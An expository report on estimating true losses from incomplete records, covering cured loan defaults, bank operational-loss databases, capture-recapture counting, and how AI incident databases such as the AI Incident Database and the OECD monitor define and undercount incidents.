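Suppose 40% of defaults cure at no cost and the bank loses 35% on the others. The average loss is 40% × 0 + 60% × 35% = 21%, or 35% if the bank leaves out the cures. Each ten-point increase in the cure share lowers the average that includes cures by 3.5 points, so a bank with a 60% cure share would report 14% even if it lost the same 35% on the defaults that didn't cure.

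As with the two lenders, either average gives the right expected loss if the default rate treats cures the same way.

Lohmann and Ohliger provide real values for the formula. In the sample they used to build their model, 41% of 2,715 defaulted companies cured. The average loss was 0.5% on the cures, 22.9% on the rest and 13.7% overall. Leaving out the cures would raise the average by two thirds. These companies cured about twice as often as the loans Galow and colleagues studied, probably in part because the sample included many smaller borrowers, half of them from southern and south-eastern Europe.

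Cure shares also vary over time. In Lohmann and Ohliger's full sample, 68% of the companies that defaulted in 2007 cured, compared with 33% in 2008 and 18% in 2009. This supports the suspicion that cures become rarer in a crisis. If so, a capital formula that assumes a constant average loss would understate crisis losses.

But a lower cure share doesn't always come with a higher average loss. Among the large companies in Global Credit Data's 2020 report, the average loss fell from 29% for 2007 defaults to 20% for 2009 defaults. Banks were trying to recover money from the 2007 defaulters during the crisis years of 2008 and 2009, while many of the 2009 defaulters had an economic recovery ahead of them. The two studies also use different samples, so combining one's cure shares with the other's losses in a formula would be a mistake.

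### Predicting which defaults will cure

The mixture formula also applies to individual borrowers. A two-stage model first estimates the chance that a borrower will cure after a default, then estimates the loss if the borrower doesn't cure. Suppose one borrower has a 70% chance of curing and another has a 10% chance, and the bank would lose 35% on either one without a cure. If cures cost the bank nothing, the predicted losses are 30% × 35% = 10.5% and 90% × 35% = 31.5%. A model that used only the overall average would predict 21% for both.

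Lohmann and Ohliger focused on the first stage. They started with 5,325 defaulted companies whose cases had closed by the end of 2018, and had 4,073 left after removing incomplete and extreme records. They used two thirds of these to fit logistic regressions, which estimate a company's probability of curing from its characteristics, and tested the models on the remaining third. The data on each company came from at least a year before it defaulted, since a bank needs to estimate losses before it knows which companies will default.

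Each model's score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen cured company a higher predicted probability of cure than a randomly chosen uncured one. Guessing would score 0.5. A model with only economic growth, industry and region scored 0.72 on the companies held back for testing. Adding details of the loan and the company's accounts raised the score to 0.79, a useful improvement, but the model still ranked many uncured companies above cured ones.

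Companies with more debt were less likely to cure, and so were companies that had pledged more collateral. The collateral result is more surprising. Lohmann and Ohliger suggest that a bank with good collateral can sell it, while a bank without any has more reason to help the company recover. If so, the cure share partly reflects the bank's choices, and two banks with equally healthy borrowers could report different shares.

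They also calculated capital requirements for 1,527 of the companies and found that including the chance of cure lowered risk-weighted exposure by 37%. The size of this reduction is unsurprising, because the capital formula is proportional to loss given default and about 40% of the companies cured, at an assumed loss of zero. The comparison mostly shows how much a bank would overstate its risk if it applied the loss on uncured defaults to every default, and doesn't show how much it would gain from predicting cures more accurately.

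*Simulation-based Evaluation of Loss Given Default Model Structures* (Ranta-aho, 2025) reviews earlier studies and finds mixed results on whether two-stage models predict losses better than simple ones. Gürtler and Hibbeln got clearly better predictions by separating loans that banks wrote off from those they didn't. Bellotti and Crook separated total, partial and zero losses, and got worse predictions than with a simple linear regression.

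Ranta-aho then created artificial loan data with different cure shares and loss patterns, and compared three multi-stage models with a linear regression. The extra stages helped most when the model could predict each loan's outcome accurately from the data, when every outcome had enough cases, and when losses differed a lot between outcomes. On average, however, the differences between models were small compared with those between data sets.

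None of the multi-stage models reproduced the two peaks, even when they separated the outcomes well. The example above shows why. Actual losses there can only be 0% or 35%, but the model predicts 10.5% and 31.5%. It would predict 0% only if the borrower's probability of cure were 100%.

The statistical method can also matter. In *Decomposing Loss Given Default*, Salko and D'Ecclesia split the consortium's European loans backed by real estate into cures, partial recoveries and write-offs. Of the methods they tried, random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, performed best.

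### Do cures really cost nothing?

The zero loss on cures results partly from the accounting. Like the EBA, Global Credit Data treats the remaining debt as repaid on the day the borrower returns to normal payment. The consortium collects data on later payments but doesn't use them in this calculation. It also leaves out the bank's internal costs, such as the wages of staff who chase late payers, but includes outside costs such as legal fees.

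The measured cost of delay depends on the discount rate. Three-month EURIBOR was below zero from 2015 to 2022, so a six-month wait for repayment cost nothing when discounted at that rate. At 5%, the same wait would cost 2.4% of the amount recovered. EU rules require banks to add five percentage points to the interest rate when they estimate loss given default. Global Credit Data calculated that the addition raises the average loss on unsecured loans from 25% to 28.6%.

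Suppose that in the earlier example each cure costs 2.4% in delay and another 1% in staff time (an invented figure), and that the 35% loss on other defaults already includes such costs. The average loss rises from 21% to about 22.4%, so a bank that left cures out of its records would miss about 6% of its losses. Treating cures as free is therefore a reasonable approximation for many purposes, but a bank with a high cure share and slow recoveries should check it.

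Some cured borrowers default again. Suppose one in ten does, and the bank then loses 35% of the debt. The average loss after a cure is then 3.5%, which matters to a bank deciding how much to trust a borrower who has just recovered. But if the pool records the new default as a separate case, that case already includes the loss, and adding the 3.5% to the cured case would count the loss twice.

Recording repeat defaults separately lowers the average loss per default. The EBA's 2017 guidelines on estimating losses therefore require a bank to treat two defaults on the same loan as one continuous default if the second begins less than nine months after the loan returns to normal. If a borrower cures, defaults again eight months later and costs the bank half the loan, the bank records one default with a loss of 50% (slightly more after discounting back to the date of the first default) instead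 of two that average 25%.

The nine-month limit prevents a bank from lowering its average loss by briefly declaring a borrower healthy. Any such limit is somewhat arbitrary. If the borrower had gone ten months before defaulting again, the bank could have kept the defaults separate and reported an average loss of 25%. The bank must also count merged defaults only once in its default rate, or it would calculate twice the real loss.

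### Why closed cases look better

A bank knows its final loss only when it closes a case, and cures close quickly. An average based on closed cases therefore includes too many cures at first.

Suppose 100 borrowers with equal debts default on the same day. Forty cure within a year, and the bank loses nothing on them. It loses 35% of the debt on each of the other 60 and closes 20 of those cases a year.

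| Time since default | Closed cures | Other closed cases | Average loss on closed cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 40 | 20 | 11.7% |
| 2 years | 40 | 40 | 17.5% |
| 3 years | 40 | 60 | 21% |

The average nearly doubles in two years, although the bank loses the same 35% on every uncured default. Real averages can rise even more because slow cases tend to have higher losses. Global Credit Data found this pattern even without discounting. It suggests that banks may recover less from complicated cases and legal disputes, or may pursue the most promising cases first.

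This bias is visible in the consortium's reports. In the 2019 report, large companies that had defaulted in 2015 had an average loss of 23%, based on 252 borrowers. In the 2020 report, the group had grown to 351 borrowers and the average had risen to 28%. If the losses on the original 252 stayed the same, losses on the 99 added borrowers must have averaged about 40%. The 2020 report gives an average of only 13% for 2016 defaults, the most recent year it covers, and this may well have risen since.

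Lohmann and Ohliger had the same problem because their sample contained only closed cases. Banks had closed 89% of the 2012 defaults by the end of 2018, but only 55% of those from 2017. The cure share reached 64% for 2015 defaults. When Lohmann and Ohliger repeated the analysis using only defaults up to 2012, the overall cure share fell from 40% to 37%, while the factors that predicted a cure stayed much the same.

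One remedy is to leave out recent years. The consortium's 2018 report stopped at defaults from 2014, and the next two reports each added one year. This means the data are always old. The 2020 report came out in May, when banks urgently wanted to know what the pandemic would do to their losses, but its most recent defaults were from 2016.

Defaults from before 2000 can bias the average in the opposite direction. Some banks can't consistently identify which of them were cures, which makes average losses in those years look too high, so the consortium leaves them out as well. It also drops the last three years of data from any bank that has left, because nobody will update that bank's open cases and the average would include only the ones that closed quickly.

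### Estimating losses on open cases

The alternative is to keep the recent defaults and estimate how the open ones will end. *Unresolved Defaults LGD Study* (Brumma, Rainone and Crecel, 2020) describes the consortium's method. After seven years in default, borrowers have usually paid about 99% of what they will ever pay. For cases open longer than that, the consortium assumes no more money will arrive and calculates the loss from the payments so far.

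The loss estimate for a newer case comes from past defaults by the same type of borrower that had been open for about as long, with about as much of the debt recovered. Suppose a borrower has been in default for two years and has repaid 30% of the debt. If half of the similar past cases closed in the following year with an average loss of 40%, and the other half took longer and lost 60%, the estimated loss is 50%.

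Brumma and colleagues applied this to loans to large companies that had defaulted between 2000 and 2018:

| | Loans | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed cases | 20,139 | 23% |
| Open cases (mostly estimates) | 1,680 | 44% |
| All cases | 21,819 | 25% |

The open cases had almost twice the average loss of the closed ones, but they were only 8% of the total, so they raised the overall average by two points. The effect was much larger for recent defaults. Banks had closed only 30% of the 2018 cases, and adding the open ones raised that year's average loss by 12 points.

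The researchers tested the method on defaults that had since closed, using only the payments a bank would have known about at an earlier date. They describe the accuracy as reasonably good but don't publish the size of the errors. The method assumes that open cases will end like similar past cases, which is a reasonable starting point in normal times, but past cases may be a poor guide in a new kind of crisis.

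The consortium now publishes two recovery rates. The "observed" rate uses only closed cases, while the "total" rate also includes estimates for open ones. The 2026 figures are below, with the observed rate first.

| Year of default | All companies | Small companies | Medium-sized companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2009 | 68%, 68% | 58%, 58% | 73%, 73% |
| 2020 | 83%, 79% | 78%, 74% | 83%, 80% |
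| Other years | 77%, 77% | 69%, 72% | 82%, 80% |

Including open cases doesn't change the recovery rates for 2008 and 2009 because banks have closed nearly all the cases from those years. For 2020, including them lowers the recovery rate for all companies by four percentage points, which raises the loss from 17% to 21%, or by about a quarter.

The correction also narrows the gap between 2020 and other years. In closed cases, banks recovered six points more on defaults from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than on defaults from other years. Including open cases reduces the difference to two points. For small companies, it falls from nine points to two. Recoveries did hold up during the pandemic, as Global Credit Data concludes, but closed cases alone make them look much better than they were.

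The estimates for 2020 are still changing. In Global Credit Data's *Annual observed recovery rate trends* (2025), the total recovery rate for that year's defaults was 80%, one percentage point higher than in the 2026 report. The observed rate was 83% in both. The two rates are also easy to confuse. The 2026 edition for small and medium-sized companies introduces a comparison of observed rates, but the 80% and 74% it gives for the pandemic are the total rates in its own tables.

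For small companies, including open cases raised the average recovery rate in the years outside the two crises from 69% to 72%. A bank that assumed higher losses on all its open cases would therefore have moved this average in the wrong direction. The report doesn't explain the increase. Perhaps most of the open cases are from recent years, when small companies may have repaid more than they did earlier. The average would then rise even if open cases did worse than closed ones from the same year.

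Even the total rate may leave out some open cases. According to the 2019 report, Global Credit Data required members to report closed defaults but only recommended reporting open ones. If banks are slower to report their most difficult cases, the total recovery rate will still be too high. A bank can check this for its own loans because it knows which borrowers are in default and how much each has paid so far.

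## Banks' operational losses: estimating what public records leave out

Every loan loss starts with a loan, so a bank's list of loans shows everywhere one could occur. The bank has no such list for its other losses, such as those that result when a trader hides a bad position, a payment system fails for a day, or a regulator fines the bank for misleading its customers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the Basel accords, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events. The definition covers fines and legal settlements but not damage to a bank's reputation.

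A single bank has few large operational losses to learn from, so commercial firms compile databases of such losses from news reports, court filings and companies' disclosures to regulators. These databases resemble lists of AI incidents. Most entries depend on somebody making the loss public, large losses are more likely to be included than small ones, and the databases don't record days without a loss. Relying on media coverage also leaves AI incident databases with too many entries about large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents.

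### What selective reporting does to an average

Suppose banks suffer 1,000 small losses of 1 unit each and 100 large losses of 20 units each. A small loss has a 5% chance of reaching a public database, and a large one has a 60% chance.

| | Small losses | Large losses | All losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number that occurred | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 60% | 10% |
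| Number in the database | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Total amount lost | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Amount in the database | 50 | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| True average loss | 1 | 20 | 2.7 |
| Average loss in the database | 1 | 20 | 11.4 |

The database contains a tenth of the losses but 42% of the money lost, so its average loss is 4.2 times the true average, even though every entry is accurate.

Better reporting would change the average too. If the reporting probability for small losses doubled to 10%, the database would hold 100 small losses and 60 large ones, and the average recorded loss would fall from 11.4 to 8.1 even though banks' actual losses had not changed.

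Dividing each reported count by its reporting probability would recover the actual number of losses (50 ÷ 5% = 1,000 and 60 ÷ 60% = 100), but the probabilities are hard to find.

### A threshold that nobody can see

Four economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston estimated the operational losses missing from public records using only the reported losses (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003, *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*). They used two commercial databases, OpRisk Analytics and OpVantage, which covered losses above $1 million. They kept only losses in the United States, because reported losses elsewhere were about twice as large and the two databases agreed on them less well.

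In their model, every loss has its own hidden threshold and becomes public only if it exceeds that threshold. A $20 million fraud appears in the databases if its threshold is $15 million, but not if its threshold is $30 million. The threshold varies with the type of loss, where it happened, whether anybody sued, and the quirks of the executives and reporters involved. It is separate from the databases' known, fixed minimum of $1 million.

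The model measures losses on a logarithmic scale, with x = ln(loss ÷ $1 million), so $1 million is 0 and $100 million is 4.6. It has two parts:

f(x) = (1/b) × e^(−x/b)

G(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − τ)))

The first, f, describes how common losses of each size are, and a higher b means more very large ones. The second, G, is the reporting probability. It reaches 50% at τ, and β controls how steeply it rises. The likelihood of seeing a reported loss of size x is then:

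f(x) × G(x) / ∫ f(z) × G(z) dz

The numerator is the chance that a loss is this size and becomes public. The denominator is the chance that a loss of any size above $1 million becomes public. In the invented example, a loss has a 100/1,100 chance of being large, and a large loss has a 60% chance of becoming public. Multiplying these and dividing by 10%, the chance that a loss of any size becomes public, gives about 55%, which is the share of large losses in the database (60 out of 110). The economists multiplied the likelihoods of all the reported losses together and searched for the values of b, β and τ that made the product largest.

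The sizes of reported losses can be used to estimate unreported ones because the model assumes a shape for f. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large events, suggests that the number of big losses falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in size. With the estimated b of about 0.65, that factor is about 35. Out of 1,225 losses above $1 million, 35 would exceed $10 million and one would exceed $100 million. But more than a quarter of the reported losses exceeded $10 million. The model attributes the shortage of smaller losses to underreporting.

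The correction is very large. The corrected figures in the first three rows of the table are calculated from the fitted curve with b = 0.65.

| Percentile of losses above $1 million | Reported | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50th | $6 million | $1.6 million |
| 75th | $17 million | $2.5 million |
| 95th | $88–93 million | $7 million |
| 99th | Over $300 million | About $20 million |

A bank that took the reported losses at face value would overestimate the 99th percentile about 15-fold.

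The reporting probabilities are less reliable. A loss of $86 million had an estimated 50% chance of appearing in each database. The 2003 draft also gives a $5 million loss a 10% chance, which looks too high. Combined with the fitted severity curve, that probability implies a median reported loss of a little over $2 million, but the actual median was $6 million. The economists revised this probability in a later version.

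The model depends on the hidden threshold being unrelated to the size of the loss. It would fail if banks tried harder to hide their largest losses. It also depends on f having the right shape, and the fit was poorer for the largest losses. The biggest loss in the OpRisk data was about $3 billion, while the model predicted $1.8 billion. Somewhat reassuringly, raising the minimum from $1 million to various levels up to $10 million didn't change b significantly.

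Using the method to count losses requires a further assumption about reporting probabilities. Suppose there were 2,000 small losses and 200 large ones, with reporting probabilities of 2.5% and 30%. The database would again contain 50 small losses and 60 large ones. Halving every reporting probability leaves the mix of sizes unchanged, so the mix can't show whether 1,100 or 2,200 losses occurred. To estimate the total, the Boston model assumes that the reporting probability approaches 100% for the largest losses. That is plausible for a billion-dollar fraud at a listed bank, but the data can't confirm it.

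The economists learned from discussions with banks that a typical large international bank seemed to have 50 to 80 losses above $1 million a year. They combined such frequencies with the corrected severity curve and simulated a million years of losses. A bank with 60 losses a year would need $600 million of capital to survive all but the worst year in 1,000 if b were 0.55, and $4 billion if b were 0.75. A modest change in b therefore changes the estimate almost sevenfold. The estimates are still of a sensible size, given that Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan Chase had disclosed operational risk capital of €2.5 billion and $6.8 billion for 2001.

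Reported losses varied between business lines, such as retail banking and trading, by more than chance would explain. The method also could not show whether this came from differences in the losses or in how they were reported, because a model in which only severity varied and one in which only reporting varied both fitted the data acceptably. The same ambiguity would arise if reported AI incidents were worse in medicine than in hiring.

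### When the cut-off is known

Banks can avoid most of this guesswork by reporting their losses to each other. ORX, an association founded in 2002, pools data on operational losses much as Global Credit Data does for defaulted loans. ORX's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011) require members to report every loss of €20,000 or more, whether or not the press covered it. The pool now holds 1,292,110 events from 79 banks, with total losses of €674 billion, according to ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026). The average loss is therefore about €520,000.

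This average also leaves out small losses, but the reporting probability is no longer a mystery. It is zero below €20,000 and, if members follow the rules, 100% above. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) gives the standard correction, which is to fit a severity curve to the recorded losses while allowing for the missing part. If F(c) is the share of all losses below the cut-off c, the likelihood of a recorded loss is:

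f(x) / (1 − F(c))

Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution, and the pool contains 1,000 of them with an average of €50,000. An exponential distribution has the convenient property that the average excess over any cut-off equals the overall average. The true average is therefore €50,000 − €20,000 = €30,000. About 51% of losses would exceed €20,000, so around 1,950 losses must have occurred in all. The pool would contain €50 million out of a true total of about €58 million. (Real operational losses include far more extreme cases than this distribution allows, so banks use other curves, but the reasoning is the same.)

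Analysts still have to make an assumption about the losses they never see, usually that losses below the cut-off follow the same curve as those above it, as *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) explains. If banks also had a separate stream of tiny losses, such as refunds for card errors, the estimate of 1,950 would be too low.

Loss data are easier to combine when the cut-off is known and every bank uses the same one. In a disclosure template from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), banks state whether they used a threshold of €20,000 or €100,000 to calculate their operational risk capital. In the exponential example, moving from the lower threshold to the higher one would raise the average recorded loss from €50,000 to €130,000 without any change in what banks lost.

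Members also have to agree on what counts as one event. ORX treats losses with the same underlying cause as a single event, so 500 mispriced trades caused by one wrong entry in a price file count once. If each trade lost €1,000, the bank would report one €500,000 event, but a bank that counted the trades separately would report nothing because each loss is below the €20,000 cut-off.

Even when reporting is compulsory, banks take more than a year on average to discover an operational loss and enter it in their books (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023). ORX's members reported their lowest total losses in five years for 2025, but some of that year's losses may not have been discovered or recorded yet. Unfinished loan cases pose a similar problem, except that a bank knows which defaults are still open but not which frauds it has yet to discover.

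### Counting what two lists both missed

When nobody can make organisations report, another approach is to compare two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then make a second catch and count how many are marked.

Suppose list A contains 200 incidents, list B contains 300, and 60 incidents appear on both. List B includes 60 of list A's 200 incidents, or 30%. If B caught 30% of all incidents as well, its 300 entries imply a total of 1,000:

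estimated total = entries on A × entries on B ÷ entries on both = 200 × 300 ÷ 60 = 1,000

The two lists contain 440 different incidents between them, so 560 are missing from both.

The calculation requires the lists to be independent, meaning that an incident on A is as likely as any other to be on B. Lists drawn from the same news coverage break this requirement. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur but the press covers only 500. List A picks up 40% of the covered incidents and list B picks up 60%, so they again have 200 and 300 entries. This time they share 40% × 60% × 500 = 120 entries, and the formula gives 200 × 300 ÷ 120 = 500, which is the number of incidents the press covered. The estimate misses the other 500 because they had no chance of appearing on either list.

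This is a serious obstacle for AI incidents because, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. The databases in the Boston study had a similar weakness. Their median losses were identical, but both vendors were reading similar news, so their agreement is weak evidence about the losses that never reached the press.

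Differences in severity can make the estimate too low even when two lists have separate sources. Suppose two independent databases each have a 5% chance of recording any of the 1,000 small losses from earlier and a 60% chance of recording any of the 100 large ones. Each would contain about 110 losses. They would share about 36 large losses but only two or three small ones, and the formula would give a total of about 314 instead of 1,100. Large losses make up most of the overlap, so both databases look far more complete than they are.

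Applying the formula separately to small and large losses fixes this in principle, but the estimate for small losses is very unstable when so few entries are shared. Two shared entries would imply 1,250 small losses, and three would imply 833.

The estimate can also be too high. If A covered only English-language news and B only Chinese-language news, few incidents would appear on both lists, which would inflate the estimated total. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If researchers recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, they would estimate 1,500 incidents instead of 1,000.

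More elaborate models can handle some of these problems. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) studied 1,562 deadly incidents at sea between 2014 and 2025, which the Missing Migrants Project had recorded along with their sources. They sorted the sources into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and other non-governmental groups, and the media. Their model divides incidents into groups with similar death tolls and reporting patterns, and they assume that the lists are independent only within each group.

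The model estimates that between 2,170 and 2,952 incidents occurred, so the project had recorded 53% to 72% of them. Small incidents had a slightly more than 60% chance of being recorded, compared with about 75% for large ones. Correcting for the missing incidents therefore lowers the average number of deaths per incident from 16.5 to 14.3, based on the model's central estimates of 35,521 deaths in 2,482 incidents.

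Zens and Sigman warn that such models rest on untestable assumptions. If the media still repeat other sources within a group, the estimated totals will be too low. Their data also covered deaths at sea, which are much easier to define than AI incidents.

### Finding a denominator

Even a perfect count of incidents isn't a harm rate. Capture-recapture gave an estimate of the deaths, but lists of deadly incidents contain no information about people who crossed safely. Zens and Sigman therefore needed further data and assumptions to estimate the risk of dying per attempted crossing, and got a likely range of up to 3.5%.

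Medical researchers sometimes know the denominator. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) covers ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Based on recorded cases, the average annual rates per 100,000 people were 0.57 for those sent to the Gulf and 0.38 for those who weren't. After correction for missing cases, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44. The ratio between them rose from 1.5 to 1.7 because under-reporting was worse among those sent to the Gulf.

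Along with their losses, ORX members report a denominator every quarter: gross income, which is roughly what a bank earns from interest, fees and trading before its running costs. ORX can then express losses per €100 of income, which lets a small bank compare itself with a large one. ORX requires losses and income to cover the same activities. Suppose a bank earns €10 billion, €4 billion of it in the United States, and reports €30 million of losses, all from outside the United States because it leaves out its US losses. Dividing by its full income gives €0.30 per €100, but the correct figure, based on the €6 billion earned elsewhere, is €0.50.

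Income is only a rough measure of the opportunities for something to go wrong. A bank that doubled its fees while handling the same number of payments would halve its loss rate without preventing any errors.

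## The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor: records of failures only

ORX's members report their own losses and the income used as the denominator for loss rates. AI developers don't report their own incidents or a denominator to the main public lists of AI incidents. The people who run these lists work mostly from news stories, and they disagree about which stories describe an incident and which describe the same one.

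### Reports, incidents, issues and variants

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database as a spreadsheet in 2018. Anyone can submit a report to it, usually a news article, and human editors review each one. McGregor put the total number of reports in the title of a May 2026 talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026).

The AI Incident Database's editors attach all reports about one event to a single incident record. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025, or about five reports per incident. One incident had 58 reports, so a count of reports would give it 58 times the weight of an incident with one report.

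The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out five tests for an incident. It must be a specific event, involve an identifiable AI system and have at least one adequate source. The AI must have helped cause the harm, meaning that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. The harm, or near harm, must also go beyond ordinary inconvenience.

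These tests exclude many failures. If a lawyer's AI tool invents a court case and the lawyer notices while drafting, the editors would normally treat that as a product error, but it becomes an incident if the lawyer files the document in court. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline don't count as an incident on their own, although one unjustified account suspension can.

The AI Incident Database's editors file a danger that hasn't yet caused any known harm as an "issue" rather than an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this category for submissions such as a story about how small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software, a weakness nobody had yet exploited.

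They also introduced the "variant", a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Editors can group a variant with the original incident instead of creating a new one. If a chatbot gives 1,000 people the same dangerous advice, the number of incidents might rise by one, or by several if the editors decide that some cases need their own records.

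Other events are hard to divide into incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the tension between recording this as one incident and recording one for each family. If 10,000 families had lost €5,000 each (invented figures), the average loss per incident would be €50 million if the scandal were recorded as one incident and €5,000 if it were recorded as 10,000. The total loss would be €50 million either way, so harm per benefit decision wouldn't change.

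### How the OECD's monitor works

The OECD's monitor automates nearly all of this work. It takes its stories from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, such as an injury, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of legal rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, the models classify around ten as incidents or hazards.

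The models also classify each article separately, and the event takes the label given to most of its articles. An event that starts out as an incident becomes a hazard if the models classify two of its three articles as describing hazards. Its label therefore depends partly on how journalists wrote the story.

The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, although a language model compares each new entry with the ten most similar old ones. Articles about a fatal crash, an investigation a month later and a court case the following year could therefore become three entries. The AI Incident Database would normally group all three under one incident.

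The OECD also changed how it classifies events in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques, and has been relabelling the earlier entries with the new method. Until it finishes, a trend that spans November 2024 has the same kind of break as a bank's default rate after the definition of default changes.

### One event, several verdicts

A third list, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, has a wider scope. Its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, covers both incidents and controversies. A public dispute about a secretive algorithm can qualify. AIAAIC also defines an incident as something that "becomes public", so an event that nobody hears about doesn't count as an incident, even an unreported one.

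Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the definitions and checked six AIAAIC entries from 2024 against them. Three of the six were doubtful. One, about scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, did not meet the OECD's definition. The other two, about Adobe and OpenAI training AI models on other people's images and videos, could qualify or not, depending on the definition.

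Agarwal and Nene quote a version of the OECD's definition that covers harm to people, property or the environment, and infringements of human rights. The monitor's current definition also includes breaches of intellectual property law. In December 2026, the OECD listed a lawsuit by Icecat, a Dutch data company, over OpenAI's use of its product database for training. The AI Incident Database's editors would probably reject that case, because under their guide, collecting data to train AI isn't enough to make an event an AI incident.

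Here is how some other events would probably fare under the two sets of rules:

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A self-driving car injures a pedestrian | Incident | Incident |
| A worker cuts the power to a robot just before it hits somebody | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| A robot detects its own fault and shuts down | Usually left out | Possibly a hazard |
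| Researchers find a weakness that nobody has exploited | Issue | Possibly a hazard |
| A court case begins a year after a crash | Another report on the crash | Probably a new entry |

The near miss in the second row matters most when comparing totals, because one database counts it as an incident and the other does not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

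### The same year in different databases

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor recorded 435 in one month at the start of 2026 and had averaged more than 300 a month, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. At that average rate, the monitor adds as many entries in five or six weeks as the AI Incident Database added in all of 2025.

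The totals differ by a similar factor. Mengesha and colleagues reported that in mid-2026 the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. On 5 May 2024, the totals for AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database were much closer, at 905 and 657 incidents.

A database with more entries doesn't necessarily record more events. For a case study on chatbots and self-harm in the United States, Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for 2025 and found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database and 77 in the OECD's monitor. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem from the OECD's entries, three individual cases remained, compared with six among the AI Incident Database's 12 entries.

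Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database keeps updating earlier years, so the published total for a past year can change. Nobody knows how many incidents from 2025 will surface later, just as a bank does not know how many frauds it has yet to discover.

The lists are hard to merge. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database shared only six data fields: ID, title, description, date, developer and deployer (the organisation using the AI system). They also found it hard to judge an incident's severity from either database, so calculating average severity requires going back to the original stories.

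### A crash and a refused benefit

Some harms pass the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe much more easily than others. The invented pass rates below are for a fatal self-driving car crash and for a benefit claim that software wrongly refuses. Each rate applies to the events that passed the previous filter.

| Filter | Fatal crash | Refused benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection: somebody can tell that harm occurred | 100% | 40% |
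| Attribution: somebody recognises the AI's role | 90% | 20% |
| Recording: a record of the harm survives | 100% | 80% |
| Disclosure: the record reaches somebody who reports it | 100% | 10% |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | 90% | 50% |
| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | 100% | 80% |
| All six | 81% | 0.26% |

Police investigate fatal crashes, and journalists write about them. When software wrongly rejects a person's claim, however, the person may assume that the decision was correct, and the letter may not mention any software. Even if a newspaper later reports a pattern of bad decisions, the AI Incident Database's editors would file the report as an issue rather than an incident if it contained no identifiable cases.

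A crash is about 316 times as likely as a wrong refusal to reach the database, although their chances of passing any single filter differ by no more than a factor of ten. If 100 crashes and 100,000 wrong refusals occurred, the database would contain 81 crashes and 256 refusals, or about three refusals per crash instead of the actual 1,000.

The AI Incident Database's coverage also depends on a few people. Agarwal and Nene found that four named individuals had submitted about half of its incidents, and one of them had submitted 23%. If that person had submitted none, and nobody else had reported those incidents, the count would have been almost a quarter lower.

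### What this does to averages and trends

As with banks' operational losses, average severity comes out too high when severe events are more likely to reach the database. If event *i* has severity sᵢ and reporting probability pᵢ, the average severity in the database will be roughly:

recorded average = Σ(pᵢ × sᵢ) ÷ Σpᵢ = true average + cov(p, s) ÷ average p

The covariance, cov(p, s), is positive if severe events are more likely to be reported, zero if severity and reporting probability are unrelated, and negative if people hide the worst events more successfully than the mild ones. The formula divides the covariance by the average reporting probability, so the bias can be large when most events go unrecorded.

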